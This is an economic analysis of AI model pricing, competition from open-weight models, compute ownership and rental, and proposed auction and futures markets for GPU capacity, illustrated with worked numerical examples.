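In July 2026, the best models cost far more to use than the cheapest. Fortune (2026) listed a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable, against $15 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anthropic has since cut its price to $40 with Fable 5.2, still more than 13 times what Amazon charges for Ergo.

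Competition became more visible over the summer. Liu (2026) reported in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that OpenAI was cutting the prices of two GPT-5.6 models by 80% and 20%, and that Anthropic had dropped plans to raise the price of Sonnet 5. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhou (2026) describes cuts of up to 99% by Chinese developers, some of which now charge different rates at peak and off-peak times, as electricity companies do.

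Average prices also fell. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tracks the daily average price across frontier and open-weight providers. Cailian Press's *Token支出指数，自峰值已腰斩* (2026) reports that the index dropped to 97 cents per million tokens at the end of August, less than half its peak a few months earlier. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that the effective price firms pay fell by 41% between March and September.

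An average like this can fall even if no seller cuts a price. Suppose companies buy 10% of their tokens at $20 per million and 90% at $0.50, for an average of $2.45. If they cut the $20 share to 5%, the average drops to about $1.48. Li Jia reports in *AI Token支出指数跌近20%，用户边际付费意愿或现降温迹象* that Silicon Data itself describes the index as a mixture of price and usage, closer to a measure of what customers are willing to pay.

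Falling prices don't prove that developers' margins are shrinking, either. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, the cost of a given result falls by 42% in six months, almost exactly as much as prices fell in Ramp's data.

### Open-weight models as a test of interchangeability

Ergo's tokens are close to a true commodity. Its providers run the same parameters and charge similar prices, so customers can switch between them with little trouble. It is harder to say whether Ergo can replace a different model, and the results of Amazon's tests vary with the type of work.

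| Model | Weights | Public coding test (DeepSWE) | Amazon's software tasks | Amazon's very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Open | 74.2% | 65.4% | 20.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9% | 58.6% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2% | 80.8% | 44.9% |
| Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3% | 85.3% | 60.1% |
| Fable 5.2 | Closed | 75.2% | 78.7% | 72.6% |

On the public test, the open models look like full substitutes for the closed ones, and Kimi beats all three closed models. On tasks that Amazon kept out of Ergo's training, the closed models are clearly ahead, and on the longest tasks Fable succeeds more than three times as often as Ergo. Amazon chose the tasks and might be expected to favour its own model, which makes the size of this gap more convincing. Ergo does beat the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, on the same private tasks, so the open models are roughly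 one generation behind on this work.

That is good enough for many businesses. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) investigated three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models and published their findings in November. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers to help with about 80,000 customer exchanges a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on one of Moonshot's models, but this became public only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model. According to the report, as covered in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading website for open models over the preceding year.

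The most direct evidence on switching comes from DoorDash, which told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but that one that is part of a larger system would take up to six months (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). So the models are mostly interchangeable, but the software that a company builds around a model can make it slow to replace.

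DoorDash and Airbnb both said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The committees' chairmen see the cheap models as a trap that creates a dependence Beijing can later exploit. They point to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to release basic models freely, review more advanced ones and keep the most sensitive at home. China can't recall a model companies have already downloaded, but it could stop supplying better ones. At the current pace of progress, a model that nobody improves would lose most of its value as a substitute within a year or two.

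### Who earns the lasting margin

Some analysts expect models to become interchangeable, which would leave developers with little profit. Charles-Henry Monchau, the chief investment officer of Syz Group, argues in the Cailian Press article that falling token prices reduce developers' revenue while their commitments to pay for compute stay the same. He thinks developers will have to rely on distribution and on the information their products store about each customer, because open models are only months behind. Du's figures show the market moving in this direction, with OpenAI's share falling from 65% to 34% in three years. But the four largest sellers together still have 81%, so the market is far from one where no seller can influence the price.

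If models did become interchangeable, the profit would go to whoever owned the scarcest remaining input. While chips are scarce, that means the chip owners, who collect $2.50 of every $3 in the Ergo example. If chips became plentiful, competition between providers would pass the savings on to users. Fortune reports that the crypto company Coinbase has already halved its AI spending by moving employees to Kimi and GLM models.

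Cloud companies can profit from cheap models even when the models lose money. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* describes Chinese developers selling models at a loss to bring customers to their parent companies' clouds. Amazon also gives away Ergo's weights and rents out chips to run it. Developers would lose influence along with their profits, though they would still choose what to train. Chip owners would decide who could run models at scale, but customers with their own chips and a downloaded model could ignore both developers and chip owners.

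The opposite view is that compute becomes interchangeable and the trained model keeps its margin. A developer can rent similar chips from many companies, but a customer with a task that only one model can finish has to buy from that model's developer. Wossnig builds this assumption into a simulation of an automated economy. Robot owners earn only a competitive return because companies can always build more robots, while the owners of AI's intellectual property collect about an eighth of everything the economy produces. In the most extreme version, their share approaches half. The simulation shows how much could be at stake, but it can't show that the margin will last, because it assumes that it does.

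Sales figures offer some support for this view. YipitData (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, although much cheaper models were available throughout. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* puts the Chinese share of tokens at between 56% and 61% in the traffic it examined, but this measures usage rather than spending. In Axios's *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), an investor predicts that open models will eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and leave 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. If each query in that 5% cost 50 times as much, the largest gap Mozilla's technology chief mentions in the same article, the closed models would receive 72% of the spending. They would receive more than half if each query cost more than 19 times as much.

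High revenue still doesn't produce a lasting margin, because each model's advantage is temporary. Epoch AI argues that the cost of reaching a given capability soon falls, and rivals' prices fall with it. A developer therefore has to keep training better models, and much of its margin goes back to chip owners. By the estimates for 2025 given earlier, Anthropic's research compute cost about one and a half times as much as its inference. The company would have needed to keep 60% of its revenue after paying for inference to cover its research compute, before paying any staff.

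Late 2026 looks like a mixture of the two. Work that the previous generation of models could do is becoming a commodity, while developers can still charge a premium for the longest and hardest tasks. If the hardest tasks keep moving beyond what open models can do, developers can keep charging that premium. If customers run out of tasks that need the best model, the premium will shrink even if the technical gap doesn't. Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, told Cailian Press that existing models may already meet the technical needs of most tasks.

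A fall in chip rents would be the clearest test. If B200 rents dropped by 30%, the chip cost in the Ergo example would fall from $2.50 to $1.75, and competing providers would probably cut their price to around $2.10. If Anthropic and OpenAI cut their prices in proportion to their own savings, their models would be priced like Ergo. If they kept their prices and customers stayed, the models would be the scarce input. Researchers would also need to know how much chip time each token takes, since a more efficient model lowers costs even when rents don't change.

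How long open models take to catch up would also be informative, if researchers measure it on private tasks. Some of their recent progress may have depended on the leading models. The committees cite an assessment by American security agencies that six Chinese developers used distillation (training a model on another model's answers) on an industrial scale. If American companies block this and the gap widens, that would suggest the cheap substitutes were partly a by-product of the expensive models they replace.

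Better evidence on margins may come from the prospectuses of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both filed confidentially for share offerings in the summer of 2026. A public prospectus would show what each company has left after paying for inference and research. One good year would prove little, but a margin that lasted through two or three generations of cheaper rivals would be much stronger evidence that the profit comes from the model.

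## Who has the compute, and why the largest buyers tend to gain more

Developers spend much of their margin on chips, so the price of tokens helps determine who gets compute. If a developer earns more from each chip than its rivals do, it can offer more for the next one. If this happens often enough, two or three companies could end up with most of the world's compute. Neither chip owners nor developers publish a full count of their compute, so the best public figures are estimates by Epoch AI, which measures ownership and use separately.

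### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. To get these figures, Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold, then divided the chips among buyers using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' reports and its own study of large data centres (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Google has the most compute, equivalent to about 5 million H100s or a quarter of the world total, and its own TPU chips supply almost 4 million of those. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so companies outside the five also gained compute, but more slowly.

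Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share has been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling probably changes it little. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, which would add at most half a percentage point. Nobody has a comparable figure for chips rented abroad.

Fewer companies control the earlier stages of the supply chain. The 80% to 95% given earlier is the highest estimate of Nvidia's share of AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of the roughly 20 million sold by all chip-makers. Google's TPUs account for much of the rest. Nvidia and Google both depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and according to Kandek (2026), in *Dylan Patel from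 SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh*, Nvidia moved fastest to secure the scarce manufacturing capacity.

TSMC in turn depends on ASML's lithography machines. *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026) puts ASML's output at about 70 of its most advanced machines a year, rising to about 100 by 2030, and says that a gigawatt of AI chips takes 3.5 machines. Even if AI took every machine, 70 more machines would let factories make at most 20 more gigawatts of chips each year. Trading compute did not cause this bottleneck, because ASML would have no competitor even if nobody rented chips.

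Nvidia has a reason to resist concentration among its customers, because if five companies buy most of its chips and some of them also design their own chips, they can bargain hard. Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* describes Jensen Huang as funding neoclouds to create a "multipolar world". This means more companies own compute, but not necessarily that more companies use it. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, rents to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which also rent from hyperscalers.

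### Who uses them

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute each of five frontier developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
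| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. How much compute that supplies depends on the mix of chips. By Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt can run about 690,000 of Nvidia's H100s, or enough of its newer GB200s to match about 1.2 million H100s. OpenAI could therefore have had anywhere from 1.3 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI narrows this range by assuming that OpenAI's chips matched what Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, the researchers also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 and got 1.64 million.

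Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on compute. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. One site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million is believable.

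How much compute a company owns is a poor guide to how much it uses. OpenAI probably used the most compute of the five, though it rents nearly all of it. Google owned about three times as much as DeepMind used. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

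The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that chips take about three months to go from sale to operation, which puts the world's working total at 16 million and the five developers' share at 38%. If the delay were six months, the total would be 12 million and their share about half. Either way, much of the compute goes to other work, including recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology, and models from smaller developers.

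OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than other companies, a pace they can sustain only while those companies have a share of the world's compute left to lose. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year.

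Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts that this will continue. In an interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), he estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI are together taking about 30% of the compute added worldwide in 2026 and will take 40% to 50% in 2027. He also estimates that the world will add 30 gigawatts in 2026. For the two developers to take 30% of that, each would have to finish the year with about 6 gigawatts, but Patel says only that both will be above 5.

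A large share of compute doesn't guarantee an equally large lead in capability. Patel estimates that the leading Chinese developers other than ByteDance have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each, and says they are not far behind. One reason is that initial training doesn't require gigawatts. Anthropic's largest initial training run used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. The leaders use most of their other several gigawatts to run experiments and serve customers. Smaller developers can therefore follow closely, but they can test far fewer ideas and serve far fewer people.

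### Bidding for a megawatt

When chips are scarce, owners can rent them to the highest bidder, and a company can bid more if it earns more from the chips. The industry measures compute in megawatts because one megawatt runs a roughly known number of chips. Patel says a megawatt of compute costs $10 million to $15 million a year to rent, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one.

His colleagues published a similar estimate of the cost in August 2026, in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026). They assume a rent of $3 per GPU-hour, or about $26,300 per chip per year. At roughly 460 chips per megawatt, that comes to $12 million per megawatt per year. They also simulated how many tokens a frontier model would produce on those chips and found that OpenAI or Anthropic could sell those tokens for more than $100 million at list prices.

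SemiAnalysis sells this research to investors, so it is worth checking against Anthropic's own accounts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. That is $2.07 of revenue for each dollar of compute, or about $25 million per megawatt at a cost of $12 million per megawatt. But much of the compute went to research and earned nothing directly. If 40% of the spending went to inference, as it did in 2025, each megawatt that served customers earned about $62 million. Patel's $50 million is therefore plausible for chips that serve customers, but it is about twice the average for all of Anthropic's compute.

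Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre comes up for rent for a year. A company that serves open-weight models could earn $18 million per megawatt from it (an assumed figure), and a frontier developer could earn $50 million. Ignoring their other costs:

- Highest bid from the open-weight provider: 100 × $18 million = $1.8 billion
- Highest bid from the frontier developer: 100 × $50 million = $5 billion
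- Rent that wins the site: just over $1.8 billion
- Left for the frontier developer: about $3.2 billion
- Extra compute that this would rent at the same price: about 178 megawatts

The developer can put the extra 178 megawatts into research. If the research produces a better model, the developer earns more revenue per megawatt and bids more for compute next time. Patel says Anthropic and OpenAI now work this way, with profits from inference paying for a growing share of their training. Developers also use outside money to pay for compute. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on how much compute a leading developer can add.

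The example uses average revenue per megawatt, but a bidder should base its bid on what the next megawatt will earn. The two figures are close when a developer has more customers than it can serve, as Anthropic did in mid-2026. Once the developer has served everyone willing to pay full price, it has to cut prices to sell the capacity of another megawatt, so that megawatt earns less and the developer should bid less for it.

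The example also has only one rich bidder. If a second frontier developer could earn $45 million per megawatt, their bidding would push the rent up to $4.5 billion. The winner would keep $500 million, enough for only 11 more megawatts, and the site's owner would collect the rest. Competition between rich buyers slows the cycle of profit and expansion, but the open-weight provider still gets nothing.

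Something like this happened when SpaceX began renting out its data centres. The LessWrong post *The warring states period frontier labs edition* reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for 300 megawatts and Google pays $920 million a month for about 150. Those prices work out to $50 million and $74 million per megawatt per year. Patel puts them at $25 million and $40 million. The post may overstate Anthropic's price, because Epoch AI reports that the deal also includes part of a second site. *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026) puts the two prices at three and four times what other providers charge.

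As noted in the LessWrong post, SpaceX can spend this money on training its own models, so the leaders' purchases may help a rival catch up. Customers also keep much of the value. Patel argues that the trading firm Jane Street makes far more from Anthropic's tokens than Anthropic does. Neither point changes who wins the auction, but SpaceX's example shows that a company whose models sell poorly can still finance another attempt if it owns chips.

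### Reserving compute before it exists

Most compute never reaches an auction of this kind, because customers sign for it before anyone builds it. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists signed compute contracts worth $730.4 billion for OpenAI, $671.5 billion for Anthropic and $70.9 billion for Microsoft, the third largest. The 89% exaggerates the two developers' share of future compute, because the total includes optional amounts and leaves out data centres that Google or Meta builds for itself. But it is a fair measure of their dominance of the market for large reservations.

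Many of these are take-or-pay contracts, which commit the buyer to pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts Anthropic's minimum payments at $276.2 billion, with $121.3 billion going to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic can leave these contracts if a supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach. Some of its other reservations start between 2028 and 2031.

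Data-centre companies want such contracts because they can borrow against them. In Patel's example, a cloud company that wants to build 100 megawatts gets a commitment from a customer and takes it to lenders. A startup may offer the same hourly price, but lenders have less reason to believe it will still be paying in five years. Builders also need to borrow less when a customer can pay in advance. Large developers can therefore get capacity ahead of small ones that offer the same price.

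How much these reservations exclude other buyers depends on what limits construction. If the limit is money, a reservation can get a new data centre built and leave everyone else with as much compute as before. If the limit is chips or power, the reservation mainly decides who gets them. Patel expects the world to add about 50 gigawatts in 2027. If OpenAI and Anthropic have reserved 45% of that, other buyers have 27.5 gigawatts left, however much they offer. Both limits apply to some extent, but the shortage of lithography machines suggests that reservations will exclude other buyers more in the later years.

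Reserving early also saves money if demand then rises. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later. According to the prospectus, the share fell because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity the company had reserved in advance.

Even so, Anthropic reserved too little. In March, Patel described its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as very conservative about buying compute, since revenue might fall short. When demand exceeded Amodei's plans, the company had to rent from SpaceX at several times the usual price. A small developer that made the same mistake would probably have had to do without the extra compute.

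Anthropic has since reserved much more compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. That $70.7 billion is about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue, so the reservations help the company only if it keeps growing.

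### When the landlord is also a rival

Chip owners could favour their own models. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, warned in 2023 that cloud companies had strong incentives to protect their investments by favouring their own products and locking customers in. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent compute to it, could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its plans from the compute it orders.

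Microsoft has the clearest motive to use its compute itself rather than rent it out. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that it rents capacity to OpenAI for about $14 million per megawatt per year, and could earn about $100 million by using the same megawatt to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers. Microsoft has the right to sell those models without paying for any of their training, and since April 2026 it has owed OpenAI no share of the revenue.

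But Microsoft can't simply take back the chips it rents to OpenAI. OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of computing has left Microsoft short of capacity for its own products, and it has signed contracts for over 10 gigawatts elsewhere. A long reservation keeps other customers out, but it also protects the customer who holds it from a provider that would prefer to use the chips itself.

Google went further and agreed to supply a rival, Anthropic, with up to a million of its seventh-generation TPUs, keeping no right to reclaim them, according to a Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026). At 2.3 H100s per chip, that is up to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all of DeepMind at the end of 2025. The report quotes SemiAnalysis, which calls the deal a structural mistake that weakened Google's own research. By the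 summer of 2026, Google was renting chips from SpaceX at about four times the usual price, even though it owned more AI compute than any other company.

So owners have not consistently favoured their own models. They have other reasons to supply competitors. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, which may give them rights over the company, and they buy its models. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues add that Google and Amazon want large customers for the chips they design. These reasons may not last. Google signed its deal when it could still treat the TPUs as spare. An owner whose own researchers have since run short of chips may ask for a way to get them back.

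SpaceX's three-year contracts already let either side cancel with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic has reserved up to $120.5 billion of compute from a competitor that could take it back in about three months. Meta may offer similar terms. It can build without a tenant because its other businesses can pay for the chips, and a 90-day clause would let it rent out compute until its own lab needs it. A neocloud can't offer such terms because its lenders want a tenant who will stay for years.

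Anthropic is trying to become less dependent. It has built software that moves work between Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, and has started a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the buildings and power and lease the compute to Anthropic. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, so few other companies that rent compute could do the same.

### Keeping the best model in-house

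A developer also has to choose between selling access to its best model and using that model for its own research. Suppose a megawatt of compute earns $50 million when it serves customers. If the same megawatt could speed up research enough to add $70 million to the company's future profits, the developer would lose $20 million by selling access. As models get better at AI research, using them internally may become worth more than selling access to them. The developer could then keep its best model to itself, or sell only limited access, and its lead would grow.

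Patel believes that the shift has begun. He estimates that leading developers devote about 60% of their compute to research and training and 40% to inference, and he expects the inference share to fall even as each megawatt used for inference earns more. Anthropic kept adding compute during the summer of 2026 while its revenue stopped accelerating, and he infers that more of the new compute went to research. But price cuts or weaker demand could also have held back revenue. Epoch AI's earlier figures for OpenAI show the opposite trend, with research taking a smaller share in 2025 than in 2024.

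There is better evidence that developers sometimes hold models back, though not that they do it to save compute. In August 2026, Patel pointed out that OpenAI had not released its Astra model and that Anthropic was holding back a successor to its strongest model, mainly, he said, because of safety concerns and regulation. OpenAI has since put Astra on sale. A gap of a few months between training and release could be due to ordinary testing. A gap that kept growing would suggest deliberate withholding, as would a developer using a model heavily in its own research for many months while refusing to sell it.

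Lost revenue could limit how much developers withhold. A developer that sells only its second-best model competes more closely with open-weight models, earns less per megawatt and can't bid as high for new chips. Shareholders may also object. Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview (and is no relation), gives the example of a developer with 20 gigawatts that moves another 10% of its compute from customers to training. If a gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, the developer would give up $200 billion a year in revenue. Investors who expect AGI might accept that, but others would want the money.

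A rental market does little to cause withholding. A developer that owned all its chips would still have to choose between using them for customers and for researchers, and higher rents raise the cost of both uses by the same amount.

### What trading adds to the advantages of size

The leading developers have several advantages that would exist even if nobody traded compute and every developer had to build its own data centres. A developer with a billion users can spread the cost of training over all of them. It also has more usage to learn from, and it can use its best model to help develop the next one.

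But the developers would be different. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of building and equipping a gigawatt of data center capacity at about $50 billion. At that price, two startups, OpenAI and Anthropic, would have had to raise roughly $165 billion to own the 3.3 gigawatts they were using at the end of 2025. Instead they reportedly paid $23.1 billion for compute that year. Without a rental market, Google, Microsoft and Amazon would probably have kept most of those chips for themselves, and the leading AI developers might all have been divisions of companies that were already among the largest in the world.

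Those startups now use the same market to outbid everyone else. They can do this because a company with a mediocre model can earn more by renting out its chips than by using them, as SpaceX did. If SpaceX couldn't rent out its chips, it would have more compute for its own models but less money, and Anthropic would have fewer chips however much it offered to pay.

Published indices and cash-settled futures have played no part in this so far. The reservations are private contracts, and they leave less compute to trade on an open market. Shorter contracts and more open trading may not spread compute more widely, though. SpaceX's deals, which can end in 90 days, are the nearest thing yet to a short-term market for very large amounts of compute, and the first two companies to sign them were Anthropic and Google.

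## How an open compute market could let more developers in

SpaceX offered hundreds of megawatts of compute at a time, which few companies other than Anthropic and Google could afford. Supporters of compute trading expect more developers to be able to buy compute in a market that sells smaller amounts to many buyers at published prices.

### What a small buyer would gain

Renting already removes the largest barrier, the cost of buying chips. A startup that needs 1,024 H100s for six weeks would pay about $31 million for the chips alone at $30,000 each, but only $2.4 million to rent them at $2.35 an hour per chip. A market could also make rentals more flexible. Computable's *Buy and sell GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026) advertises an auction of H100 servers by the calendar week. Buyers had until the end of July to submit sealed bids for any weeks between August and January.

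A public price would make it harder for providers to hide favouritism. In private negotiations, a provider can quote a startup a higher price than a favoured customer, or turn the startup away because it competes with the provider's own models. Anonymous bidding would make both harder. Fluence, which auctions GPU clusters, hides the identities of buyers and providers until the deal stage, according to a company announcement in Fortune (2026). A provider might still back out at that point, and a published price wouldn't stop it from giving its largest customers discounts.

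Hedging could help smaller neoclouds borrow. To get a loan, they usually need a large AI developer to commit to being a customer for at least three years, according to Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*. By the time the data center opens, there is almost never any capacity left for anyone else. If a neocloud could lock in its rental prices by selling futures, it might be able to borrow without such a customer and rent to many small ones. In *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler, 2026), Don Wilson of DRW, which backs Silicon Data, calls these instruments "essential to reducing the cost of capital".

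A lender would still prefer the large customer, because futures protect a neocloud against low rents but not against unrented chips. Suppose a neocloud owns 1,000 H100s and sells futures on a month's rent for all of them at $2.35 an hour. Rents then fall to $1.60, and it can rent out only 70% of the chips.

- Rent collected: 700 chips × 730 hours × $1.60 = $817,600
- Gain on the futures: ($2.35 − $1.60) × 730,000 hours = $547,500
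- Total: $1,365,100
- Income from a take-or-pay customer at $2.35: $1,715,500

The futures reduce the neocloud's shortfall from 52% to 20%, but a lender that expects repayment from the full $1.7 million may still refuse the loan.

Resale would let a startup reserve capacity without risking the company on one project. Suppose it reserves 512 H100s for a year at $2.35 per GPU-hour and abandons the project after four months. It still owes about $7 million for the remaining eight months. If it could resell that time at $1.90 per GPU-hour, it would recover $5.7 million and lose $1.3 million. Computable offers something similar, a standing quote to buy back unused hours, though the customer has to accept its price.

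Startups could resell their reservations only if providers allowed transfers, and a neocloud whose lender approved one tenant may not want a different one. Resale prices could also be low when startups most need to sell, because a new technique that reduces the number of chips one startup needs will probably lead other startups to sell their reservations at the same time.

### The American government's version

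The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* adopted the argument for wider access in July 2025. Its passage on open models says that companies seeking large-scale compute must often sign long contracts with hyperscalers, "far beyond the budgetary reach of most academics and many startups". It recommends "improving the financial market for compute" and points to spot and forward markets in other commodities as proof that this can work. The plan assigns the task to the government's standards institute, the White House science office and a National Science Foundation pilot programme that gives researchers computing resources.

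The plan doesn't explain how a forward market would reach the people it is meant to help. Interconnect calls the mechanism "a black box but an intriguing one". A forward market makes most sense for a startup that has money but can't commit to a three-year contract. A university department that can't afford $2.4 million for six weeks of H100s gains little from knowing next spring's price. The plan's next recommendation is more useful to academics. It is for the government to work with technology companies to give researchers access to private computing, models and data.

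### Bidding for a whole package

Shorter rentals make it harder to train a model, because a training run needs chips in one place for consecutive weeks, and a buyer who bids for each week separately may win only some of them. Combinatorial auctions solve this by letting buyers bid on all the weeks as one package. In July 2025, Auctionomics and OneChronos announced a partnership to build a compute market. Paul Milgrom, a Stanford economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2020 for his work on auctions and helped design the American government's auctions of radio spectrum, co-founded Auctionomics. OneChronos already runs combinatorial auctions for shares, where, according to Markets Media, a trader can offer to buy one stock only if they can also sell another at a chosen price difference.

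An auction for compute would work in four steps:

1. Data-centre owners list their capacity in blocks, each with a type of chip, a place and a period.
2. Each buyer lists the packages it would accept and what it would pay for each. Bloomberg reports that AI agents would turn instructions in plain English into structured bids.
3. Software searches for the combination of bids with the highest total value that doesn't sell any block twice.
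4. Each winner receives a complete package, and the losers pay nothing.

Suppose data centres in Texas and Ohio each offer 512 chips for the first half of March and the same chips for the second half. That makes four blocks, and three companies want them.

| Buyer | Acceptable package | Bid |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | Texas for the whole month | $1,000,000 |
| Startup (alternative) | Ohio for the whole month | $900,000 |
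| Bank | Texas for the first half | $560,000 |
| Biotech company | Either site for the second half | $450,000 |

If the owners auctioned each block separately, the startup might bid $500,000 for the Texas chips in each half of the month. It would lose the first half to the bank and win the second, leaving it with two weeks of chips, which are useless for a month-long training run.

The combinatorial auction compares complete outcomes. Ignoring the owners' minimum prices, the main candidates are:

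- Startup in Texas, biotech company in Ohio: $1,450,000
- Startup in Ohio, bank and biotech company in Texas: $1,910,000
- Bank and biotech company only: $1,010,000

The second outcome wins, and each of the three buyers gets a package it wanted. The startup gets its second choice of site, which makes room for the bank. The buyers would be unlikely to reach this arrangement by calling two providers separately.

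The search quickly gets harder as blocks are added, because four blocks can make 15 different packages and 40 can make more than a trillion. Gensyn, which is building a rival market, argues in *From Bundles to Time* that combinatorial auctions are too slow and that a market should instead sell slices of time on standard grades of hardware. It limits this argument to jobs that a customer can pause, resume and verify. A developer can pause a large training run by saving its progress, but still needs thousands of chips together to resume it.

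The auction also doesn't favour small buyers, because the chips go to whoever bids the most. A frontier developer that bid $2 million for all four blocks would win them, and even $1.8 million might be enough. Winners in Computable's auction pay what they bid, so each small buyer has a reason to bid less than its limit and hope that the others make up the difference. If the startup bid $850,000 for Ohio, the bank $500,000 and the biotech company $420,000, their bids would total $1.77 million. The frontier developer would then win with $1.8 million, although the three together valued the chips at more than that.

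In August 2026, OneChronos was still waiting for approval from federal regulators. Its chief executive told Axios that month he expected the market to be operating by the end of the year.

### Why small lots aren't enough

Unlike cash-settled futures, auctions and resale deliver machines, but so far they have delivered far fewer than the largest training runs use. Fortune reports that Fluence's marketplace opened in August with just over 6,000 GPUs in 13 countries. Its example lots ranged from 176 H100s in South Korea to 1,024 B200s in Canada. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,384 H100s. Fluence's entire marketplace had little more than a third as many GPUs.

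Those chips also have to be close together. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that a large model is too big for one chip, so developers split it across many chips, which exchange results at every step. Links inside a server carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, and links between servers carry tens. An ordinary internet connection is about a thousand times slower than that. The chips also work in lockstep, so one failure can stop them all. One Meta training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The paper concludes that such a cluster "cannot be assembled ad hoc". A developer has to build one or rent one from somebody who has.

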